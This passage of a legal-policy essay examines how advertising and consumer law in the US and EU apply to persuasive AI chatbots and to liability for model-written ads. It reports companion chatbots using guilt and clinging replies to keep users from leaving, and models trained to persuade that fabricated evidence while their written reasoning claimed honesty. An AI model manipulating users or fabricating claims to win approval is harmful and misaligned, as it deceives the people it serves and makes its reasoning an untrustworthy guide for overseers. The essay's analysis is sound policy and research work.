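The legal risk is greater when the model varies the facts it gives each reader as well as the wording. If the purifier chatbot tells sceptical customers that the device removes 40% of pollen in a bedroom, but gives trusting customers only the 99% figure from the test chamber, the trusting customers get a half-truth.

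A company could look for such differences by creating pairs of simulated customers who differ in only one trait, then comparing the claims and omissions in the model's replies. Williams and colleagues used a nearly identical pair to illustrate how differently their model treated gullible and independent users. They knew which trait to vary because they had built it into the experiment. A company would have to find the relevant traits itself, perhaps by collecting its model's most misleading replies and checking what the customers who received them had in common.

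## Which persuasion do the rules on misleading advertising not reach?

Checking a model's claims and omissions won't reveal every problem with how it persuades. A chatbot can push someone into a purchase through guilt, urgency or persistence while describing the product accurately. Advertising law also doesn't cover falsehoods a chatbot might spread about a tax or an election, because nobody is selling anything.

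### What companion chatbots do when people say goodbye

Companion chatbots are apps that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Many make money from advertising, subscriptions or paid extras, so they benefit from long conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these chatbots do when a user tries to leave.

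The researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user of six apps, exchange four pairs of messages with a chatbot, and then say goodbye. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used at least one tactic that the researchers classed as emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, used none of these tactics in 200 conversations.

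They then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people, who talked to a purpose-built chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. Participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated the company behind it on scales from 0 to 100.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Would stop using the app | Company deserves to be sued |
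|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 45.6 | 16.6 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 43.0 | 17.2 |
| "*Grabs you by the arm*… No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 73.8 | 37.4 |
| "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 60.2 | 20.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 47.9 | 16.2 |
| "I exist solely for you… I need you!" | 0.93 | 70.0 | 31.0 |

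The promise of "one more thing" worked best, keeping people for an average of 98 seconds, compared with 16 seconds after the neutral farewell. The researchers' analysis suggests that curiosity was one reason, while enjoyment didn't explain the effect of any tactic. They also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave.

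People rated the "one more thing" reply as more manipulative than the neutral one, but they were no more inclined to quit the app or see the company sued. As with the sponsored book recommendations, penalising a model for complaints could therefore remove the clingy replies but leave the "one more thing" reply, which was the most effective.

The experiment may not predict how long real users would stay. The researchers told people when to say goodbye, and anyone promised "one more thing" has to write back to hear it. The study also doesn't show that a reward for engagement produced the tactics in the apps. Some apps offer characters created by users, and a model playing a possessive lover might write such lines because its training data included similar fiction.

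Most of these replies make no factual claim. "I need you!" arguably does, but the FTC would have to show that reasonable users were likely to believe it.

### The unfairness test

The FTC can act against some forms of pressure under its separate power over unfair practices, which applies even when no one holds a false belief. Section 5(n) of the FTC Act, added in 1994, requires substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC may use established public policy as evidence, but not as the main basis for its decision.

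In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC illustrated unfair pressure with the case of the Holland Furnace Company, whose servicemen took customers' furnaces apart, then refused to reassemble them until the customers agreed to buy parts or services. A customer could understand this situation and still have no good alternative.

The companion chatbots are a harder case. Under the 1980 statement, substantial injury usually involves money, health or safety, and emotional harm alone will not ordinarily be enough. A small harm to many people can count. If a million users a day each stayed 82 seconds longer, as in the experiment, together they would lose almost 23,000 hours a day. But the FTC would have to persuade a court that lost time is an injury, and that people couldn't avoid it by closing the app.

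The case would be stronger if the chatbot used the same tactics to sell a lonely user a subscription she couldn't afford. She would have lost money, and her attachment to the chatbot might explain why she couldn't simply leave. The company could argue that companion apps comfort their users, but the FTC could answer that users would still have that comfort if the chatbot let them leave.

### How children's advertising became a warning

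The FTC applied unfairness much more broadly when it tried to ban advertising to children. The options in its 1978 proposal included banning all television advertising to children too young to understand its purpose, and banning advertisements for the most sugary foods to somewhat older children. Fentonmiller recounts that *The Washington Post* warned the plan would make the agency "a great national nanny".

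Broadcasters, advertisers and food companies lobbied against the plan. Congress let the FTC's funding lapse briefly in 1980, then passed a law that barred the agency from adopting the children's advertising rule, or any substantially similar one, on grounds of unfairness. The law also suspended the FTC's power to make other advertising rules on those grounds. The FTC issued its policy statement on unfairness later that year, partly to reassure Congress, and dropped the children's proposal in 1981. Congress later wrote the statement's main limits into law as Section 5(n).

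Because of this history, the FTC's power over unfair practices is better suited to individual cases with evidence of serious harm than to a general rule against manipulative chatbots. Such a rule would cover a vast range of ordinary selling, and the FTC would have to show that the injury outweighed the benefits across all of it.

However, one of the practical problems in 1981 may be less serious for chatbots. FTC staff accepted that young children could not evaluate advertising and concluded that only a ban would help them, but that a ban was impractical because young children watched many programmes alongside everyone else. A chatbot deals with one person at a time, and that person's age may be known or inferable, so a rule could restrict what chatbots say to children without changing what they say to adults. The 1980 law could still block such a rule if it concerned advertising and relied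 on unfairness.

### Aggressive practices in Europe

European law addresses pressure more directly. Under Article 8 of the UCPD, a commercial practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and thereby leads them to make a decision about a product that they would not otherwise have made. A practice also counts as aggressive if it is likely to have these effects. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure, even without physical force, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision.

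Article 9 lists what authorities must consider:

- the timing, place, nature and persistence of the practice
- threatening or abusive language
- exploitation of a serious misfortune that the trader knows about
- burdensome obstacles to cancelling a contract or switching to another seller
- threats of action that would be illegal

These factors fit chatbots fairly well. Timing is relevant when a plea appears just as someone tries to leave, and persistence is relevant when the chatbot repeats it. The directive doesn't settle whether a company "knows" about a bereavement or other misfortune that a customer has mentioned only to its model.

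The directive also bans some practices outright, such as giving consumers the impression that they cannot leave the premises until a contract is formed, or telling them that the seller's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy. The arm-grabbing chatbot and the one that begs its user to stay resemble these practices, but neither asked anyone to sign a contract or buy anything.

The directive doesn't require harm to health or finances. It may apply even if a companion app's user buys nothing, because the European Commission's 2021 guidance treats continuing to use an online service as a decision that the directive covers. It is harder to say whether "one more thing" *significantly* impairs freedom of choice when the user can leave with a click.

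### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they materially distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities has the same conditions. Article 5(1)(a) also requires that the technique appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.

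The Act's preamble describes significant harm as a sufficiently important adverse effect on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. Persuading someone to stay for a minute would not cause such harm, but deepening a depressed user's dependence until they stopped seeing friends or seeking treatment might. The preamble also says that common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves manipulative.

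The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the Act's bans in February 2025. Since August 2025, violations of the bans have carried fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's main proposal to amend the Act, in November 2025, focused on delaying and simplifying other duties and did not seek to change Article 5(1)(a).

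The Commission has also planned a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative interface designs, addictive features and similar practices. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. A proposal would not bind companies until the European Parliament and the member states' governments had agreed on a text.

### Which rule covers which tactic?

The courtroom experiments by Wei and colleagues measured pressure as well as falsehood. The researchers divided 11 forbidden tactics into four "distortive" ones, which misstate facts, and seven "coercive" ones, which apply pressure. Training on belief alone increased the average number of different forbidden tactics used per game by more than 25%. Belief coercion, as in "I urge you to update your belief", was among the tactics that increased most.

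The table matches their tactics to the legal rules most likely to apply if a seller used them on a customer.

| Tactic | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| False information, misrepresentation, false promises, rumours | Deception | Misleading practice |
| Authority impersonation | Deception | Misleading practice |
| Procedural manipulation | Deception if it misstates the rules, otherwise possibly unfairness | Misleading or aggressive practice |
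| Threats | Unfairness, if the injury is substantial | Aggressive practice |
| Creating dependency | Unfairness, if the injury is substantial | Possibly undue influence; the AI Act if the harm is significant |
| Social punishment, discouragement | Rarely any | Aggressive practice, if severe or persistent |
| Belief coercion | Usually none | Usually none |

Wei and colleagues class impersonating an authority as coercive, but a chatbot that pretends to be a doctor is making a false claim, so ordinary deception law covers it. That law does not cover belief coercion, which involves no false claim. For example, a salesperson who says "I urge you to buy this" has broken no rule.

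A company that penalised its model only for breaking the law would therefore allow much of this pressure. The legal tests also depend on how badly a practice affects people, which no program can determine from the text alone. For example, the message "You're leaving already?" may be harmless to most users but distressing to someone who is isolated.

### Why misleading advertisements lack constitutional protection

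Political persuasion is outside advertising law for a different reason. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to regulate speech, but it protects commercial speech less than other kinds, including political speech. The core of commercial speech is advertising that does "no more than propose a commercial transaction", as the Supreme Court put it in 1973.

The main test comes from *Central Hudson* (1980). New York had banned electric utilities from promoting the use of electricity, in order to save energy. The Court asks four questions about such a restriction:

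1. Does the speech concern a lawful activity, and is it free of misleading content?
2. Does the government have a substantial interest in restricting it?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
4. Is the restriction no more extensive than necessary?

New York's ban failed on the fourth question because it also stopped utilities from promoting devices that would save electricity. A misleading advertisement fails on the first, so the government can prohibit it without answering the other three. The Court reasoned that the Constitution protects advertising because it informs buyers, which a misleading advertisement does not do. The Court also observed in 1976 that advertisers can usually verify claims about their own products, and that their desire for profit makes regulation less likely to deter them from advertising.

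These reasons don't apply to politics. Voters disagree about what the facts are as well as what they mean, and officials who could punish false political claims would be judging their own critics. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which a man had been convicted of falsely claiming to hold the Medal of Honor. The lead opinion rejected a general rule that false statements are unprotected, though it distinguished lies told to obtain money or other benefits. Defamation law still applies to some political falsehoods.

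### The free-speech case against the FTC's proposal

The FTC's 2026 proposal on steering concerns speech that is hard to classify as commercial or noncommercial. An AI company sells its assistant, but most of the assistant's answers don't propose a sale.

Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, argue that the FTC has no power over those answers. They accept that product advice shaped by a hidden financial interest may be deceptive, but they say the FTC cannot enforce a general promise of accuracy without deciding which answers are accurate. Encyclopedias have long promised impartiality, and the FTC has policed how publishers sold them but never whether the articles were biased.

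In 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to act on a complaint about Fox News' slogan "Fair and Balanced". According to Fentonmiller, he said judging the news was a "task the First Amendment leaves to the American people, not a government agency".

Critics also rely heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' decisions about what to display as protected editorial choices. The ACLU (2026) argues that decisions about what a model should say are similar. It distinguishes these decisions from uses of AI that amount to conduct, such as screening job applicants, which governments can regulate.

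Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF add that the proposal discriminates between viewpoints because its examples of distortion single out one side of a political debate. A future FTC could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines. They also object that the disclosure the FTC wants would force a company to express a contested opinion about its own work, namely that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy.

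Fentonmiller gives the example of Truthly, a chatbot that openly promotes its Catholic outlook and also promises the truth. Its developer has disclosed the bias, but the FTC might still have to decide whether the promise contradicts the disclosure.

### The best reply

The FTC bases its theory on companies' marketing, so it can reply that a claim made to sell a subscription is commercial speech, even if the product itself generates protected speech. The FTC can check some of these claims without judging any of the product's answers.

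*FTC v. Agora Financial* (2020), which Szóka and colleagues discuss, supports this reply. The case concerned a book sold as a way to reverse diabetes. The federal court declined to judge the book's medical theories, but it found that two advertising claims could be unlawful misrepresentations. The publisher had said that the method had nothing to do with changing one's diet, although part of it was about diet. It had also said that the method was scientifically proven to work in 28 days, although it had no test to show this.

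A company's claims about training can be just as easy to check. If it advertises that "sponsors never influence our recommendations" but rewards its model for sponsored sales, its training records would prove the claim false. Training records could also disprove a promise that no political goal played any part in the reward. A claim that a model is "truth-seeking" is harder to check, because the FTC could test it only by deciding what is true.

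Szóka and colleagues object that speech without an economic motive cannot be commercial, and that the FTC is wrong to call a company's motive irrelevant. But in *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), which they cite, the Supreme Court expressly declined to require every feature it discussed. A company that markets a paid assistant also has an economic motive for its marketing, even if its motive for training the assistant is political.

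This reply also makes some disclosure requirements easier to defend. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that the government may be able to require purely factual disclosures, and what a company rewarded its model for is a fact. A company could state "We trained this assistant to increase sales of sponsored products" without having to say that the assistant is biased.

The reply supports a narrower policy than the one the FTC proposed. It works for specific claims about payments, rewards and instructions, but it doesn't justify inferring a promise of the "best answer" from general marketing and then deciding which political ideas make an answer worse.

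### Where the evidence is political

The largest experiments on trained persuasion, including Hackenburg and colleagues' study of more than 42,000 people, concern political issues, which this law doesn't reach. If an American campaign used a similar reward model to choose its chatbot's replies, the chatbot might tell voters, without evidence, that a proposed tax would close their local hospital. That claim could easily be false, likely to mislead and important to their decision, but Section 5 wouldn't apply because voters are not being sold anything.

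States that have tried to directly regulate AI-generated political content have faced constitutional objections. The ACLU cites federal court rulings from California in 2025 and Hawaii in 2026 that treat such content as protected speech.

The UCPD doesn't cover ordinary campaigning either, since it applies only to commercial practices. The AI Act's ban on manipulation isn't limited to commercial practices, but a regulator would have to show significant harm, which is hard for one changed opinion or vote. An EU regulation on political advertising requires labels that identify who paid for an advertisement, but doesn't set a general test of whether it is true.

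The First Amendment restrains governments, so an AI company can voluntarily apply the advertising standard to political text. It could require evidence for each factual claim about the hospital, as it would for one about an air purifier, and penalise its model for making things up. But if it rewarded the model only for changing people's minds, the FTC could not use deceptive advertising law to stop it.

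## Does it matter that nobody intended the deception?

A company that uses a trained model to sell products might argue that it never meant to mislead anyone. It could say that it trained the model to get clicks, that the training favoured false claims because they got clicks, and that no employee wrote the text. This defence fails if a regulator only wants the text withdrawn, but it has a better chance if the regulator wants a penalty or wants a manager to pay personally.

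### A wrong date on a cable bill

None of the three conditions in the FTC's 1983 test for deception concerns the advertiser's state of mind. The FTC (2025) repeats that test in an overview of its powers. The FTC's 2026 proposal on steering exempts honest errors, but a false product claim in an advertisement is deceptive no matter how it arose.

European law is more explicit. In 2010 a Hungarian named Szabó wanted to cancel his cable television and asked his provider, UPC, what period his latest invoice covered. UPC replied that it ran to 10 February 2011. The correct date was 10 January, and someone had apparently typed a 2 instead of a 1. Szabó cancelled from the February date, and UPC billed him an extra 5,243 forints. The consumer authority fined UPC 25,000 forints, but a Budapest court cancelled the fine, partly because UPC had not intended to mislead him.

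In *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the reply was a misleading commercial practice. UPC's lack of intention was "entirely irrelevant", because the UCPD lets authorities act without proof of intention or negligence. It also did not matter that UPC had made the mistake once, with one customer, over a small sum, or that Szabó could have found the right date elsewhere.

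A company whose sales chatbot gives one customer a wrong date is in the same position as UPC, and the authority doesn't have to find out why the model got it wrong. The court said that national authorities could still consider intention when setting the penalty, along with how often the practice occurred and how much harm it did.

### When a state of mind counts

American law also separates whether an advertisement is unlawful from what the advertiser must pay. The table lists what the FTC, a competitor or a prosecutor must prove about the defendant's state of mind. A trade regulation rule is an FTC regulation that defines a specific practice as unfair or deceptive.

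| Aim of the case | State of mind required |
|---|---|
| Order to stop a deceptive practice | None |
| Refunds for breaking a trade regulation rule | None |
| Refunds for other deceptive practices, after a final FTC order | A reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent |
| Civil penalty for breaking a trade regulation rule | Actual or fairly implied knowledge that the act is deceptive and that the rule prohibits it |
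| Civil penalty for a practice the FTC condemned in another company's case | Actual knowledge that the practice is deceptive and unlawful |
| Money from a manager | The manager knew or should have known |
| Presumption that consumers were deceived, in some Lanham Act cases | Deliberate deception |
| Conviction for fraud | Intent to defraud |

Under Section 19 of the FTC Act (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*), refunds after an order depend on what a reasonable person would have known, not on what the company actually knew. If a model invents an endorsement by allergy specialists, a reasonable person who compared the pitch with the product facts would know it was dishonest. It is harder to say what a reasonable person would have known at a company where nobody read the pitches.

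TechFreedom, a think tank critical of the FTC's wish for easier access to refunds, defends this higher standard as a matter of fair notice in its *Letter to Sens Cantwell and Wicker re 13b Reform* (2021). It calls the "unfair or deceptive" standard "amorphous" and argues that companies should know what conduct it covers before they have to pay.

To prove *actual* knowledge, the FTC typically shows that it sent the company its earlier decision or a summary. According to the law firm Hunton's *FTC Uses Civil Penalty Authority in Rayon-as-Bamboo Cases*, the agency relied on 2010 letters that told 78 retailers to stop advertising rayon as bamboo. The FTC could send similar letters to companies that train sales models, but a letter would prove only that they knew the law, not that they knew what their models were writing.

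In Lanham Act cases about implied claims, a competitor usually needs survey evidence that the advertisement misled people. Some courts presume that it did if the competitor proves that the advertiser intended to deceive. That presumption would be hard to apply to a company that merely trained its model on clicks.

### What the chief executive knew

Managers may not know about their company's deception. Tushnet (2014), discussing an appeal by a manager named Kimoto, explains that courts can issue an order against individuals who took part in the deception or had authority to control it. To make them pay, the FTC must also prove knowledge. According to Justia's *FTC v. Ross* (2014), a summary of another appeal, it is enough that the person should have known. The trial court had found that the defendant knew about the deception, or was at least recklessly indifferent to the truth or had intentionally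 avoided it.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Corpay, Inc.* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit reached different results for a company and its chief executive. Corpay sold fuel cards to businesses and advertised that customers could limit some cards to "Fuel Only". But their employees could use those cards to buy snacks and beer, and one customer complained of more than $208,000 in gift card purchases. Corpay showed new staff a slide that called "Fuel Only" a "misnomer".

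The court upheld the judgment against Corpay on this claim. But it sent the claim against the chief executive, Ronald Clarke, back to the trial court because the FTC had not established that he had "some knowledge" of the deception. It upheld the judgment against him on the other four claims. One of these concerned fuel discounts, and the head of sales had emailed Clarke in 2017 that smaller businesses had received little or no rebate since the start of 2015.

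Training records could have the same effect as Corpay's slide. If an engineer's log shows fabrications rising during training, the company will struggle to claim it didn't know about them. The FTC would still have to connect the log to the manager who approved the model.

### Do models recognise their own fabrications?

Wei and colleagues looked for a state of mind in the model itself. They call it *deception* when a model recognises that the evidence doesn't support a claim but presents the claim anyway, and *hallucination* when the model doesn't recognise this.

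To tell the two apart, Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims that their prosecutor models had made before training, after 50 steps and after 100. They then asked the model from each stage whether the claims were true. In one version, the model saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, the researchers replayed the trial until just before the fabrication, when the judge interrupted to ask the question and demand a truthful answer.

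When shown the same fabrications, models from later in training accepted more of them as true. They also made more mistakes when acting as prosecutor. Fabrications from late in training were easier to identify, so they hadn't become subtler. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrication is not deliberate.

The test has two weaknesses as evidence of what a model recognises. First, it included only fabricated claims, so a model that had become more likely to answer "true" to any claim would produce the same result. Second, in the courtroom version, the model was answering the judge it had been trained to persuade, so a wrong answer could be either a failure to recognise the fabrication or a further attempt to win the case.

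The models also wrote out their reasoning before each argument, and some of it looks more deliberate. In one case, a horse-dealer was accused of assaulting an attorney on 3 November 1849. The researchers had given the model a list of forbidden tactics. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it would avoid all of them, including false claims, and would present a letter from the attorney's secretary. In the argument, it then dated the letter 1 November, "just one week before the assault", and wrote that it matched estate records. The evidence contained neither the date nor the records.

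In a forgery case, a model trained on belief alone reasoned that it needed more evidence to remove the judge's doubts. It listed what would help, ending with "a tape recording or a confession made under oath". It then presented a recorded confession in its argument, although tape recorders did not exist in the period the cases come from.

A court might infer intent from such notes if a human prosecutor had written them. The inference is weaker for a language model. The forbidden tactics were in its instructions, so repeating them doesn't show that it recognised them in its own argument. The reward also didn't depend on whether the reasoning matched the argument, so the reasoning may not reliably show why the model wrote what it did.

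Neither result settles the legal question, because the defendant is a company or a person. Even if a model knew that a claim was false, a court would need a rule attributing that knowledge to the company. The company might also have known when the model didn't, because it had the product facts and the training records.

### A definition based on behaviour

Some researchers define deception by AI systems without assuming that a model has a human mind. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues (2023) define deception as intentionally causing another agent to believe something that is false and that the deceiver does not believe. They infer both intention and belief from how the agent behaves as circumstances change.

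Suppose a model says that a plastic watch case is silicone. To test whether it intended to make shoppers believe this, imagine that they were certain to believe it whatever the pitch said. If the model would then do just as well without the word "silicone", it probably used the word to create that belief. To test whether the model itself believes the claim, researchers could check whether it acts as though the case were silicone when it has another task, such as giving cleaning instructions.

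This definition is useful for finding out what training has done to a model, but it would make a poor limit on advertising, because a company could comply by training a model to act as though its sales pitch were true. The courtroom tests suggest that training can make a model worse at recognising its own fabrications. If the model then acts as though they were true, they no longer count as deception, even though they mislead just as many shoppers.

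### Ayres and Balkin's proposal

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that the law should stop looking for intentions inside the model. They compare AI programs to agents that act for people and create risks but have no intentions of their own. They also argue that a company shouldn't be able to lower its duty of care by replacing a human agent with a program.

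They propose two methods that courts already use for people and corporations. The first is to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The second is to require the people who design, maintain and use the program to take reasonable care, in cases where the law would require proof that a human acted recklessly, knowingly or on purpose. Where the law already holds humans to a stricter standard than reasonable care, the same standard would apply to AI.

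Courts require a guilty state of mind in cases about threats or defamation of public figures, partly because people who fear liability for honest mistakes may stay silent. Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that there is no reason to give a program the benefit of this requirement, because it has no political liberty to protect and no fear of being sued.

They apply the proposal to defamation and copyright, not advertising. When a model accuses a real person of invented crimes, they compare its developer to the maker of a defective product. The developer would have to choose training material carefully, test the model, filter harmful output and deal with new problems as they appear. A warning to users would not excuse a careless design.

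In advertising, the proposal would have little effect on whether a text is unlawful, since the FTC doesn't have to prove intent or carelessness. It would mainly affect penalties. A company that rewarded its model for clicks and never checked the results could owe a penalty for failing to take reasonable care, even if nobody knew about the false claims.

The proposal is also most open to objection here. The knowledge requirement for penalties protects speakers from self-censorship, but if TechFreedom is right, such requirements also ensure that a company has fair notice before it has to pay. A company needs that notice whether a copywriter or a model writes its advertisements. Ayres and Balkin could reply that "reasonable care" gives enough notice, but that standard would be vague until courts or regulators had said which checks it required.

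*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person. It cites experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed strategies. This approach could distinguish a model that repeatedly invents endorsements from one that gets a date wrong, a difference that a single standard of reasonable care might obscure. But a company's penalty could then depend on disputed evidence about the model's behaviour.

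### Does published research give a company "knowledge"?

Under existing law, the FTC might try to reach a careless company through the words "knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". Suppose a company trains a sales model on clicks alone, and the model invents a satisfied customer. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has banned fake consumer testimonials. The FTC could argue for a civil penalty as follows:

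1. Published experiments show that rewarding a model only for persuasion can increase fabrication.
2. A company that trains such models should know about this research.
3. The company used such a reward and did not check the model's claims.
4. The circumstances therefore imply that it knew its advertisements would contain fake testimonials.
5. They also imply that it knew fake testimonials were unlawful.

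Saying that it hadn't read the research would help the company little, because the test refers to objective circumstances. The company would also struggle to deny knowing that fake testimonials are illegal. The weakest step in the case against the company is inferring from a known risk that it knew the model had actually produced fakes.

The research findings are inconsistent, so a company could reasonably have expected a problem without knowing that it had one. Fabrications rose sharply in the courtroom experiments, but misleading sales pitches rose far less in El and Zou's experiments, and some of their training on social media posts reduced disinformation.

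A satellite television company raised a similar defence in *United States of America v. DISH Network L.L.C* (2020), a Seventh Circuit case about illegal telemarketing. DISH said it had not known about each individual call by the retailers who sold its service. But the trial court had found that DISH knew what the retailers were doing, which is much stronger evidence than general research about what retailers tend to do. DISH also said its contracts told the retailers to obey the law, but the Seventh Circuit held that such general instructions did not protect it from liability. Telling a model to be honest would probably be no better a defence, especially since the prosecutor models fabricated evidence despite such an instruction.

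It would also be difficult to prove that a company knew its conduct was unlawful. No FTC rule bans training a model on clicks alone, so a company can't know that such training is prohibited. The FTC would have to prove knowledge about the testimonials themselves. The research on the training's effects helps show that the company knew of a risk, but not that it knew it was breaking a rule.

The company's own records could supply the evidence of knowledge that the research lacks. Suppose it tests its model, finds that 2.6% of pitches contain a fake testimonial, and publishes 10,000 more without checking them. It should expect about 260 of them to contain fakes, even though it can't say which ones. Ayres and Balkin cite a rule from the law of intentional injuries that treats people as intending results they know are substantially certain. By analogy, a court could find that this company knew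 it was publishing fake testimonials.

This could discourage companies from testing their models, since a company without test results can more easily claim ignorance. The words "fairly implied" reduce that advantage, because a court can also consider complaints, unusual sales figures and a decision to switch off an available check. But implied knowledge can support a civil penalty only where a trade regulation rule covers the false claim. It would not be enough if the model invented a silicone watch case instead of a customer and no such rule applied.

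## Who is liable for a misleading text that a model wrote?

Only a company or a person can be held liable for a misleading text that a model wrote. Suppose the maker of an air purifier types "A quiet purifier for your bedside table" into a writing tool that a platform has trained on click data. One of the tool's suggestions adds "Recommended by allergy specialists", although no specialist has recommended the purifier. The maker selects that version and three others, and the platform runs all four. A reader with hay fever believes the endorsement and pays $200 for the purifier.

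The published design of Meta's AdLlama fits this example, since the advertiser selects every text that runs. But as Jiang and colleagues explain, Meta's delivery system then favours the best-performing versions, so Meta helps decide how many people see each one. An advertiser can also take an idea from a suggestion and retype it, which would make it hard to prove where a false claim came from.

### The advertiser

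Under Section 5, the maker is responsible for the endorsement even though a model drafted it. The claim is false, buyers are likely to believe it and care about it, and the maker has no evidence for it. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in 2025, wrote in his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that the law should punish people who lie with generative AI "no differently than if they use quill and parchment".

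In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for its chatbot's misleading answer. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that a passenger could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and it awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

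The decision doesn't bind American courts, but two states have ruled out similar arguments by statute. Under Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, a company accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that it did so autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the harm and whether it was foreseeable. They can also argue that someone else was partly at fault, so a purifier maker sued in California could still blame the platform.

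The maker would also struggle to claim ignorance, because it read the endorsement and knew that no specialist had given it. An advertiser can more easily claim ignorance when a tool assembles the advertisement from parts the advertiser has approved. *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes another Meta tool, Dynamic Creative, which mixes images, text and other components to produce a different version for each viewer. The purifier's maker might approve the sentence "removes 99% of pollen" for use with a picture of the test chamber, and never see it next to a picture of a bedroom. The maker would still be responsible for the misleading combination, but the FTC would find it harder to prove the knowledge that some penalties require.

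### The advertising agency

If the maker had hired an advertising agency, the agency could be liable too. The FTC considers how far an agency took part in preparing an advertisement, and whether it knew or should have known that the claims were deceptive. A federal appeals court applied this test in *Standard Oil Co. of California v. FTC* (1978) to the agency behind a series of petrol commercials. Under the FTC's guidance for small businesses, an agency can't simply accept a client's assurance that it has evidence for its claims. An agency would probably be liable if it accepted the endorsement from the tool without asking who the specialists were.

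A company that supplies the writing tool does much of an advertising agency's work, but its staff may never see the advertisement. It is therefore hard to establish what the company should have known about a particular product, such as a purifier. The FTC would have to rely on what the company knew about its model in general, such as how often the model invented endorsements in tests.

### Supplying the means to deceive

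The FTC has another doctrine, called "means and instrumentalities" liability, for companies that help others deceive. It comes from the 1922 Winsted Hosiery case. Winsted argued that it had deceived nobody because the shops that bought its underwear knew the wool labels were false. As Ferguson recounts, the Supreme Court held the company responsible anyway because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers.

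The FTC applied the doctrine to generative AI in a case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing service. For $29 a month, subscribers could generate unlimited text of 43 kinds, including emails, product descriptions and, from April 2021, testimonials and reviews. In one example from the FTC's *Complaint*, a user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the tool wrote a review by a delighted owner, inventing the details that the dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat.

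Rytr's records showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One produced over 39,200 in a month for "replica" designer handbags and watches. The FTC alleged that Rytr had supplied the means to deceive and that offering the service was also an unfair practice. It argued that the review tool had little or no legitimate use, so its likely purpose was to help subscribers post fake reviews.

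The FTC announced the case against Rytr and a proposed settlement in September 2024, with two of its five commissioners dissenting. Ferguson, one of the dissenters, objected mainly that the FTC had not identified any published review written with Rytr. He also thought the tool had an obvious legitimate use in helping real customers draft honest reviews. If a tool were unlawful because someone might deceive people with it, he argued, pencils and word processors would be unlawful too. He accepted that the supplier of a tool with lawful uses can be liable, but only if the supplier knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the tool to break the law.

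Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that the drafts weren't Rytr's own representations, because users chose the tone and decided whether a review would be favourable and whether to post it. She also saw value in details that the user hadn't supplied, since a draft that mentions shedding might remind a dog owner that the shampoo had made the shedding worse.

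Lawyers outside the FTC also found the case unusual. According to Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*, the FTC typically combines such a claim with an allegation that someone actually deceived consumers. Consumer Reports (2024), by contrast, told the FTC that fake reviews persist because violators, including platforms that facilitate the reviews, face too few consequences.

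In December 2024 the FTC voted three to two to approve the settlement, which barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. Rytr had already withdrawn the feature.

A year later, the FTC cancelled the settlement by two votes to none, with Rytr's consent. The White House had told the agency in its AI Action Plan to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. But the FTC also gave a legal reason, stating in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the facts in its own complaint did not amount to a violation of Section 5.

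### What the reversal leaves of toolmaker liability

The FTC kept the doctrine. It listed three situations in which a supplier can be liable and found that Rytr's conduct fitted none of them. An ad-writing tool trained on clicks could fit two of the three.

| Situation | Rytr | Ad-writing tool trained on clicks |
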